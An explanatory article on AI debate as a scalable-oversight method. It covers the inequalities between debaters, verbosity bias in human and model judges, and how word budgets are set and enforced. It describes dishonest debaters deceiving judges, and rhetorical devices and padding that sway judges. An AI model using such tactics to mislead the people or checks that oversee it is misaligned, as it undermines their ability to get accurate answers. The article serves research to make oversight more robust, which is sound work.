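# Argument length limits and unequal debaters in AI debate

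## How does AI debate work, and in what ways can the two debaters be unequal?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Researchers treat debate as a form of scalable oversight, which aims to keep human feedback accurate when AI systems know more than the people rating them. The judge's verdict can be used as the answer to the question, or as a reward for training the debaters, who then learn to argue in whatever way wins debates.

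### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder cases, an answer has flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also be flawed, as might any criticism of that criticism. Their solution was a game in which two debaters answer each other's objections until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to judge.

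Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses and neither benefits from letting the other's false claim pass.

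In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement attacks the one before it, and a debater who switches to a new answer has in effect conceded. The debate can be short because it follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration for and against the two places. If both debaters are strong, either would have raised a better objection had one existed, so the single path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

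A counting problem shows how much debate can reduce what a judge must check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below about a million. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false, and Bob names a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge has checked the additions and one number instead of a million numbers. In complexity theory, a judge with polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size) can use debate to decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks one system's answer can decide questions in NP, a class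 most theorists believe to be much smaller. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy for debates with human judges.

Those debates work only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, a claim left for experiments to test. Under a rule that bears on length, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent made several points, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for points they leave unanswered. Without the rule, a debater could win by making more points than the opponent could answer. Someone still has to find the flaw, so the rule is harder to rely on against obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can easily locate.

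Their one experiment used handwritten digits in place of language. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, three each, to a small image classifier acting as judge. One debater claimed the true digit and the other had to commit to a false one. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the true claim won on 88.9% of images when the debaters chose the six pixels. The tasks differed slightly, since the classifier chose among ten digits on its own but only two in a debate. However, the liar got credit for an image if any of the nine false digits would have won. The debaters were about as equal as possible, since they had the same budget of pixels and used the same search program with 10,000 simulated continuations per move.

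### Why the debaters need to be evenly matched

The method requires the debaters to be equally matched. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger Alice could get away with false claims because Bob would be unable to expose them. In the vacation example, if Bob has never heard of expedited passports, Alice wins because of what Bob did not know.

The prime-counting game shows that an equal word limit can fail badly to make up for unequal ability. Suppose Alice can count the primes and Bob cannot. At each split, she puts her error in one half and tells the truth about the other, and Bob has to guess which half contains the error. If he picks the wrong half even once, the dispute moves to a count that is true, and Alice can win by being honest from then on. Bob's chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million, even though both debaters have said equally little.

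Irving and colleagues' proposed remedy is self-play, in which the same trained network, with the same weights, argues both sides. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe the original idea as a debate between "two equally capable AIs". In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compare debate with the courts, where critics complain that outcomes depend on the advocates' skill and that American prosecutors have more money and easier access to police and laboratories than the defence. The paper suggests that an AI debate might avoid differences in skill and information by putting an identical model on each side.

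The debaters may be far more capable than the judge, and debate is meant to bridge that gap. One debater may also be more capable than the other, which can make debate fail even with a good judge. Most experiments vary only the gap between the debaters and the judge. In their main experiments, Kenton and colleagues kept Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and changed the judge, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also holds the debater constant and varies only the judge's capability.

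In self-play, the debaters are copies of one model, so they start with the same knowledge and trained skill, but their tasks differ. One may have to defend a falsehood while the other defends the truth, one may speak after the other, and an experimenter can let one copy write more drafts. When the debaters are two different models or two people, they can also differ in knowledge and skill.

### Six inequalities between debaters

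The easiest inequality to see is in the amount of text. A debater with 300 words can make more claims and cite more evidence than an opponent with 100 words has room to answer. Some judges also have a verbosity bias, a tendency to favour the longer argument more than its content deserves. Experimenters respond by giving both debaters the same word budget, a cap on how much each may submit per turn or per debate.

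A word limit restricts what the judge reads, but not how long a debater thinks or how much computing power it uses. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave each debater a scratchpad for reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge could see. They also used best-of-N, in which the debater drafts N arguments and submits the one that another model rates most persuasive. With N at 16, a debater writes about 1,600 words of drafts to submit one 100-word argument, not counting the scratchpad. The practical rule is to give both sides the same model and the same number of drafts. Theorists have tried to make this rule unnecessary. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of computing steps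 even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

Debaters can differ in knowledge even when they think equally hard, if one has read a document that the other has not. Giving both the same sources solves this simple case. Irving and colleagues also considered letting each debater read the other's activations (the network's internal numerical states) from earlier steps. The opponent could then easily discover an intentional lie, but might still find it hard to refute before a judge who cannot read activations.

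Even when two debaters have the same amount of text, computing power and knowledge, one can be more persuasive than the other. For example, one may choose a quotation that strongly supports its case, while the other chooses a weaker one of the same length. Self-play removes this gap because both debaters are the same model. When the debaters are different models, a word limit can't remove the gap because it limits only how much they write, so researchers can only measure it.

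Speaking order can also make debaters unequal. When they take turns, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying, and in the last round nobody can answer that reply. The standard correction is simultaneous turns, in which neither debater sees the other's argument for that round. Irving and colleagues suggest two alternatives: the debaters could play twice with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading, or the judge could award compensating points, as in Go, where the player who moves second receives 6.5 points. Separately, a model acting as judge may prefer whichever answer is labelled A, so Khan and colleagues had model judges read every debate twice, with the answers swapped.

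The inequality that comes from assigning sides is harder to classify. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, to see which the judge picks, and this gives the debaters different tasks. Some answers are easier to defend than others, and models trained to be honest often concede when told to argue for a false one. If the debater with the false answer concedes, the judge picks the correct answer without being tested. Khan and colleagues gave both sides nearly identical prompts and chose plausible false answers to keep concessions rare.

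A debater can also be at a disadvantage when it argues against its own beliefs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their positions on moral and other subjective questions, then had them debate. The models persuaded the judge, a weaker model, more often when they argued for their stated beliefs. But when another model compared individual arguments in pairs, it rated those written against the debater's belief as better. The questions had no correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether the models would be more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones.

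The usual way to offset any advantage from the assigned side is to have each debater argue both sides and average the results. This measures skill fairly, but the two sides should not be equally easy to argue within a debate. Debaters must do better when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, or the verdict carries no information. Limits on text, time and turns are meant to keep other advantages from outweighing this truth advantage.

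### A story the judge cannot read

To test this, an experimenter needs questions with known answers that the debaters can answer and the judge cannot. In 2018 few AI systems were better than people at tasks people cared about, so Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information from the judge, which replaces a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more".

The substitute that became standard uses QuALITY, a dataset of reading comprehension questions about long texts. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both took science fiction stories from it, typically 6,000 to 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Because the stories are invented and mostly obscure, people can rarely guess the answers from general knowledge. Both teams kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. They used two of the four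 answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting incorrect one. The debaters can consult the whole story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote.

Quotations need to be checked because a debater could make up a different plot if the judge has not read the story. In Khan and colleagues' system, a program searches the story for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as verified if it finds an exact match and unverified if it doesn't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. The check confirms only that the words appear in the story, so the opponent has to point out when a quotation is taken out of context.

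Michael and colleagues ran their debates mostly with people. Nineteen participants, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges, and the researchers also tested GPT-4 as a debater. The two debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then spoke in sequence, and the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round. Debaters were not held to equal thinking time. Dishonest debaters often took longer, and the delay would have given them away, so the judge saw neither speech until both were in. Because the debaters were mostly people, the researchers could not make the two sides equal in skill.

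Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. Their standard debate had three rounds of simultaneous turns and a limit of 150 words per argument, so the judge read at most 900 words. In an interactive version, the judge could ask questions after each round.

Both teams compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues alone before the judge and defends the correct answer half of the time. The judge may question the consultant but hears no opponent. Consultancy is meant to mimic a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings, where the rater can rely only on what a possibly mistaken system says. The consultant gets 1,500 characters per turn in one study and 300 words in the other, twice a debater's allowance, so that the amount of text is comparable and the difference between the setups is the presence of an opponent.

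The hidden story gives the debaters information the judge lacks, but Kenton and colleagues point out that future systems may also reason better than people. They therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model. Neither kind of task creates a gap between the debaters, since both see the same material on each question.

### Self-play, cross-play and the Elo rating

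Debaters are equal in self-play, where two copies of one model debate each other. They can be unequal in cross-play, where different models debate, or the same model debates itself with different amounts of drafting. Khan and colleagues used a cross-play tournament of twenty debaters to measure how persuasive each one was, and used self-play to measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Their accuracy figures for debate therefore come from debates between equals, and don't directly measure how well judges do when a strong liar faces a weaker honest debater.

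For the tournament they borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Each debater receives a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often each debater wins:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

If a debater leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so the expected win rate is 1/1.56, or about 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Only the differences between ratings affect the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues had every pair debate with the answers assigned both ways, then computed the ratings that brought predicted win rates as close as possible to the observed ones.

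They also gave each debater one Elo rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. The first rating minus the second is the truth advantage, which determines the predicted accuracy in self-play. If a model rates 100 points higher on the correct side, the formula predicts that the judge will pick the correct answer in about 64% of debates between two copies of it. If the dishonest debater is instead a model rated 100 points above the original on both sides, the two debaters' ratings are equal and the prediction falls to 50%.

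Elo ratings can be misleading for comparing unequal debaters because they measure how often each debater persuaded a particular judge, regardless of why. If one debater writes 300 words per turn and the other writes 100, any wins the first debater gets from the extra length raise its rating as if they came from skill.

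## Do judges favour the longer argument?

Khan and colleagues tried several ways to improve their debaters, including critique-and-refinement, in which a second model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more often than a baseline debater's, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge just preferred more text.

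### The tournament of 100, 200 and 300 words

Khan and colleagues told two models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The six debaters competed in a tournament over 291 questions about the science fiction stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Elo ratings rose with the number of words, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge had a verbosity bias.

On its own, the tournament shows only that longer arguments won more often. The extra words leave room for more quotations, and an unbiased judge could find the better-supported argument more convincing. A reasonable judge may also give weight to points that the shorter argument had no room to answer. Judges are biased towards length only if they still prefer the longer argument once we account for the extra evidence and the unanswered points.

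A longer limit for both debaters should help the judge if longer arguments win because they contain more evidence, but it adds only noise if they win because the judge takes length as a sign of quality. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they average each debater's results over correct and incorrect answers. They would rise whether the extra words helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones or the reverse.

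The content of the extra words also matters. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues let debaters submit only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, where a dishonest debater can lie more easily. Two hundred extra words might therefore raise accuracy if they are quotations and lower it if they are commentary.

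The word limit in Khan and colleagues' main experiments kept such differences in length small, but it did not show how much of the longer debaters' success came from the judge's bias.

### An experiment with human judges

People may also favour longer arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this, along with three other ways of swaying a judge, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

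Language models wrote debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the puzzle website had suspected most. Each debate had six speeches, in which both sides described the case, made their accusations and then replied to each other. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones. The judges read only the debate, so they depended on the debaters much as Khan and colleagues' judges did.

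For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and sixteen altered ones. In an altered debate, one side used a device that might exploit a weakness in human judgment:

- **Anchoring:** the speaker picks one opening fact and keeps treating it as the standard against which to weigh everything else.
- **Fallacies:** the speaker uses faulty reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones possible.
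- **Jargon:** the speaker describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- **Verbosity:** the speaker argues at greater length.

Each device appeared in four debates per story, twice on the side accusing the culprit and twice on the side accusing the innocent suspect. Including the plain versions, there were 68 debates. Testing each device on both sides let the researchers distinguish whether an argument won because of the device or because it was true.

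The researchers recruited 400 people online. Each judged one debate and earned a $0.50 bonus for identifying the culprit. They excluded two people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute, a cap that was not in the preregistered plan. Of the remaining 369 participants, 297 had judged an altered debate and 72 a plain one.

When the researchers analysed the devices together, they found that participants were more likely to choose a side if it used one. Participants chose side A in 66.9% of debates where side A used a device and in 49.7% of debates where side B did. The estimates from the statistical model, which also takes the plain debates into account, are 69.3% and 52.0%. Moving a device from B to A changes both sides, so the researchers halved the difference to get a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the device (95% confidence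 interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The plain debates fit this account less well. Participants chose side A in 70.8% of them, a higher raw figure than when side A had a device. Speaking first gave side A an advantage, but it also spoke first in the altered debates, so this doesn't explain the difference. With only 72 participants, the high figure may be due to chance. Even so, the evidence for the shift comes mainly from comparing the altered debates with each other rather than with the plain ones.

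The results for the separate devices are less certain.

| Device | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 | .209 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 | .315 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 | .401 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 | .401 |

Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but only 72 people judged a debate with a longer side, and the interval runs from slightly below zero to 22 points. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by four to allow for the chance that one of four tests will look significant by luck. The study therefore doesn't establish that verbosity alone sways human judges. It also gives no reason to think that verbosity works better than the other devices, since differences this small between the four could easily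 arise by chance (p = .956).

Each device helped the true accusation as often as the false one, so the shift did not make judges less accurate in this experiment. Participants identified the culprit about half the time with or without a device. Accuracy could fall if a dishonest debater used such devices more than the honest one. An accuracy of one half also means that judges learned very little from the debates overall about who was guilty, although accuracy varied from 72% for one story to 29% for another. People who are close to guessing are probably easier to sway than people who have seen decisive evidence, so the same devices might change fewer verdicts in more informative debates.

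Judges recognised verbosity more often than the other devices. Of the 72 people who read a debate with a longer side, 15 identified both the side and the device, compared with six people for each other device. Across all four devices, participants who identified the side using one chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Noticing a device may protect a judge from it. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid prompting people to look for it, so some participants may have called the side they had just rejected biased. Participants who identified the side using a device were no better at finding the culprit.

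### Why the human result is not a measure of length

The longer arguments contained more reasons as well as more words. Liu and colleagues defined verbosity as using more words than necessary to make the same argument, but they instructed the model to add a supporting reason with its own facts and explanation. A plain accusation gave one reason in three sentences, while the longer version gave two reasons in five. An added reason also lengthened the reply from five sentences to seven. A judge who favours the side with two reasons over the side with one may be weighing the evidence sensibly.

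In a debate about a stolen necklace, the longer side accused an innocent colonel. One participant commented that this side was more persuasive because it drew attention to the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets, where he could have hidden the necklace. The pockets belong to the second reason the researchers had prepared against the colonel, which only the longer version includes. This judge reached the wrong verdict, but apparently because of the extra evidence and not the length of the speech.

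The opponent also had no chance to respond to the added reason, because the researchers altered one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Changing only one side makes the comparison cleaner. In a live debate, the effect might be smaller because the opponent could point out that the second reason is weak, or larger if answering it used up space that the opponent needed elsewhere.

The researchers also screened the altered debates before showing them to people. They gave each one to six language models and compared each model's verdict with its verdict on the plain version. They kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. Because the 8.6-point shift comes from devices that had already worked on at least one model, a typical long-winded argument would probably have less effect.

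This selection is a reasonable way to test whether judges are vulnerable, because a debater trained to win, or one using best-of-N, would also keep the versions that persuade. But it is a poor way to measure the effect of length alone, because the screen can favour versions whose added reason happens to be strong. The debates were also fairly similar in length. Judging by the minimum reading times imposed on participants, the debates ran from about 610 to 830 words, whereas the longest arguments in Khan and colleagues' tournament were three times as long as the shortest.

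### Padding and truncation

A better test changes the length of a text without changing its content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran such a test on language models that compare two answers to a question, outside debate. In one set of 50 pairs, each pair contained a short answer of about 64 words and a padded version of about 178. A model wrote the padding under instructions to elaborate without adding facts. A judge that considers only content should call these pairs a tie or slightly prefer the short answer.

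A judge who never prefers the padded answer might be good at ignoring filler or might be unable to recognise a fuller answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Soumik added 25 pairs in which the longer answer was better. He made the shorter answers by cutting complete answers of about 485 words at a sentence boundary after roughly 40% of their length. A judge of content and a judge who merely prefers length should both choose the complete answer, so the truncated pairs are informative only in combination with the padded ones. A judge who is indifferent to both length and content would show no preference on the padded pairs and pick the complete answer only half the time.

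Soumik scored the padded pairs by taking the share of verdicts for the longer answer and subtracting the share for the shorter one. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer answer, and 0 means no overall preference. He repeated the test with a prompt that made the judge reason step by step.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
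|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

All five models could recognise a complete answer, but three of them also preferred padded answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer. That lean amounts to six verdicts out of 50, which is weak evidence of a preference, and it disappeared when the model reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning shifted GPT-4o further, from close to neutral to a clear preference for the longer answer. The prompt can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and a bias measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

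In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the version that was supposed to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik correctly counted preferences by actual length, so choosing the original in those pairs counted as preferring the longer text. A judge who chose the original in all 16 because it was better written would gain 0.32 on the score without any liking for padding. This could account for all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, but not all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Llama's.

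### Other evidence on model judges

Soumik ran his tests between April and June 2025, and developers have since released newer versions of most of these models. The screening stage of Liu and colleagues' study provides a little evidence on how later models judge actual debates. Their appendix lists each model's verdict on each debate, and sixteen of the debates had a longer side. Each model had already favoured that side in the plain version of eight of these, so it could move towards the longer argument only in the other eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in seven, GPT-5.4 in six, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none.

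The screen inflates these counts because it discarded any debate in which no model changed its verdict. The longer side also had an additional reason here, as before, and four stories are too few to rank the models reliably. But all six models read the same debates, so the screen doesn't easily explain why one changed its verdict in most cases and another never did. Together with Soumik's results, this suggests that experimenters need to test the particular judge they use rather than rely on a general rule that language models prefer longer text.

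Having a second model challenge the judge does not seem to help. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a different use of debate, in which a judge compares two answers and then defends its verdict against a critic whose prompt encourages disagreement. The study measured how often the verdict stayed the same when one of the answers was lengthened. When the model R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B judged alone, 73.6% of its verdicts on one benchmark stayed the same. After one round with a second copy of the model as critic, the figure was 65.4%, and two further rounds barely changed it. On a second set of questions, it fell from 73.2% to 61.3% in the first round. In that set, the lengthened answer was the one people had rejected, so a judge that switched to the longer answer was choosing the worse one.

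The measure counts any change of verdict, including changes away from the longer answer. Arguing with a critic might make a judge less consistent in general, and discussion also made verdicts less stable when Ma and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. Their results show that discussion makes verdicts less robust to added length, but not that it makes the judge favour longer answers more.

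### How to measure verbosity bias in a debate

None of these experiments isolates the effect of length in a debate, but together they suggest how to do it. An experimenter could take a finished debate between two sides of equal length and write two longer versions of one side. The first would make the same claims with the same quotations in more words, and someone other than the writer would check that it added nothing. The second would use the same number of extra words to present new evidence. If the padded version gained 3 points with the judge and the version with new evidence gained 12, the verbosity bias would be 3 points, and most of the longer argument's advantage would come from its content. A version with some of the evidence cut would show whether the judge notices when evidence is missing.

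The experimenter should give the longer versions to the honest and the dishonest debater equally often, as in Liu and colleagues' design, and report the results for each separately. If length helped both equally, that would show a bias that makes debates noisier. If it helped the dishonest debater more, that would show that length favours false answers, which an average over both debaters would hide. The experimenter should also keep every version that passes the content check, whether or not it swayed a judge.

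It would help to run the test both with the opponent's speeches fixed and with an opponent who can reply. With fixed speeches, the test measures how the judge responds to length. An opponent who can reply might tell the judge that the longer speech repeats itself, or might waste words answering the padding. Only a live debate can show which happens more often.

Formatting also needs to stay constant, since a longer text has more room for headings and lists. Soumik gave his five judges the same content in two versions, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists, and four of them strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of these pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers.

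Such a study would need more judges than Liu and colleagues had for any one device. Their estimate for verbosity had a standard error of 5.8 points with 72 participants. By a rough calculation from that figure, an experiment would need about 150 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 11 points, and about 600 to detect a shift half that size. The effect of padding without new evidence may well be closer to the smaller size.

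## How are equal word budgets set, and do they keep the judge accurate?

Experimenters give both debaters the same word budget before a debate. Without a reliable estimate of verbosity bias, they can't correct the verdict for length afterwards. The budget has to leave room for a complete argument, and the debaters have to keep to it.

### Choosing the limit

Michael and colleagues chose their limit by first debating and judging among themselves. They found that debaters didn't always fill a generous limit and sometimes couldn't fit a complete argument into a tight one. They settled on 750 characters per speech, or about 130 words, and noted that other kinds of questions might need different limits.

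Their cap on the length of each speech limits the gap between the two debaters. They also cap quotation at 250 characters per speech, which keeps the judge less informed than the debaters. Without this second cap, the debaters could gradually reveal the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate helps a judge who knows less.

A cap on each speech doesn't limit the whole debate if the judge can keep asking for more rounds, so Michael and colleagues also penalized length. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the debate. If a judge is 90% sure of an answer and that confidence is accurate, their expected score before the penalty is about −0.47. At 92%, it is about −0.40. The gain of 0.07 exceeds the penalty, so another round is worth requesting if it would raise the judge's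 confidence by two percentage points. Debates between people revealed 3.5% of the story on average.

Khan and colleagues applied a single limit to the whole argument, including quotations. Under this limit, two debaters can write the same number of words but present different amounts of evidence. Claude models used more quotations than the other models, but shorter ones. Stronger debaters tended to use longer quotations that matched the story.

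### Making debaters keep to the limit

Language models only approximate the length they are told to write. When Khan and colleagues asked for a set number of words, most arguments came out near the target. GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to it, but Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words too many. If the instruction were the only control, a debater could gain an advantage by exceeding the limit.

They therefore added a filter. The prompt asks a debater for 100 words, and a program generates three drafts for every one it needs, so a debater using best-of-16 starts with 48. The program rejects any draft under 70 words or over 150. If too few drafts pass, it fills the remaining places with rejected ones, shortening any that are too long and marking where it cut them. When a cut falls inside a quotation, the program closes the quotation so that it can still check the fragment against the story.

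This procedure makes the arguments only roughly equal in length. One debater may write 150 words while the other writes 70. An argument below 70 words can also get through when no valid drafts are left, because the program doesn't lengthen short arguments. In self-play these differences should average out, unless true and false answers take different numbers of words to defend. In cross-play they may persist, since a model that usually writes 140 words keeps an advantage over one that usually writes 90.

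Methods for improving an argument can also make it longer. In critique-and-refinement, when a critic listed five suggestions, debaters adopted all of them and ignored the word limit. Khan and colleagues restricted the critic to two bullet points and 150 words, but the refined arguments still tended to be longer than the others.

Some experimenters state a word limit without describing any way of enforcing it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debaters were told to stay within 100 words per turn, to keep human judges attentive, and its main text mentions no filter or truncation. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so they would probably overrun by similar amounts. The same instruction would be a weaker safeguard if the debaters were different models. Khan and colleagues ran four experiments with human judges before they began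 to enforce a limit.

### What words, characters and tokens each miss

A word limit counts a long technical term the same as a short word, so it favours a debater who writes densely. It is also hard to apply to formulas, computer code and languages that don't put spaces between words. A character limit avoids these problems, but long words and names use up more of it. If the honest debater's case depends on a fictional character with a long name, that debater loses more space with every mention.

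Token limits are easy to impose because language models produce text in tokens. But different models divide text into tokens differently, so the same limit can allow one model more text than another. This problem doesn't arise in self-play, where both debaters divide text the same way. Experimenters must also decide whether the limit covers private reasoning, because if it does, a debater that reasons for longer has less room for its argument.

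None of these counts measures how much the opponent has to answer. "He lied, stole the map and sabotaged the engine" makes three accusations in nine words, and the opponent may need a sentence and a quotation to answer each.

Equal length limits count repeated evidence the same as new evidence. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 for both debaters, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people working under the same limits. The two copies of GPT-4 together introduced 127 characters of new quotation per round, out of a possible 500, while two people introduced 362.

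### Why a consultant gets twice the space

Both teams double the consultant's word limit so that judges have about as much to read in a consultancy as in a debate. In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, this gives the consultant 900 words per transcript to argue for one answer, while each debater has 450. An experimenter can equalise how much each expert writes or how much the judge reads, but not both. Equalising what the judge reads rules out a longer transcript as the reason for debate's advantage, but dishonest consultants may still mislead judges more often because they have twice a debater's space.

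Equal allowances also don't guarantee equal amounts of text, as Michael and colleagues' figures for human experts show.

| Average | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters per round, out of 1,500 | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| New quotation per round, out of 500 characters | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Consultants left a third of their allowance unused, so a debate round contained 31% more text than a consultancy round. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, which makes debates about 89% as long. Debates were shorter on either measure, and their judges saw less of the story but were more accurate, so the amount of text doesn't explain debate's advantage in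 this study.

### Accuracy under equal budgets

The two teams' main results show how often judges chose the correct answer in each format.

| Study | Experts | Judges | Limit per debater | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 750 characters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 750 characters | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 150 words | 88% | 78% |
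| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 150 words | 76% | 54% |

Michael and colleagues' result for human experts comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the difference between the two is only just significant (p = .04). The debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June, and some participants changed in between. When the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, the result remained barely significant (p = .049). They estimated that flaws in the questions would limit even a perfectly informed judge to about 92.5% accuracy.

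With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage, although the limits were the same. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges on its own. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the incorrect answer and 74% when it argued for the correct one. Human consultants arguing for the incorrect answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Another reason is that GPT-4 debated poorly, which equal budgets don't make up for. It repeated quotations and often failed to address what its opponent had written.

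Khan and colleagues used stronger debaters, with best-of-16 sampling. In their main test with people, which had 953 judgements on 47 questions, debate beat consultancy whether or not the judge could ask questions. Given only the question and the two answers, people chose correctly 60% of the time and models 48%. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both, while consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and 6 for models. The human baseline came from a different batch of questions, so the comparison for people is approximate.

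In many of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater used the available space badly, so a higher limit wouldn't necessarily have helped. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge had got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them. Honest debaters often left out a passage from the story that settled the question, and they also repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of presenting new ones. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

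Other errors could be due to a lack of space. In 26% of the wrongly judged debates in Khan and colleagues' study, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. If the answer depends on many small hints across a story, 150 words may be too few to present them. The honest debater failed to respond adequately to the opponent's arguments in 26% of the wrongly judged debates as well, though the two groups may overlap. The debater could have run out of room or overlooked the arguments.

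### Experiments that changed the length

The results so far show that judges can be accurate under an equal budget, but not that the budget made them accurate, because neither team's main experiment compared different budgets. Khan and colleagues did vary length in a tournament with arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words, but they set longer arguments against shorter ones and measured which debaters won. Testing how the budget affects accuracy requires giving both debaters a small budget in some debates and a large one in others.

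Khan and colleagues compared two argument lengths in the fifth of their experiments with human judges. They had just surveyed the judges, and nine of the 16 who replied said longer arguments were easier to judge, while six said length made no difference. One condition of the experiment required 80 to 110 words per argument and the other 300 to 350. Over three rounds, a short debate would contain at most 660 words and a long one at least 1,800. The judges read finished transcripts and made 578 judgements on 32 questions, counting both debates and consultancies.

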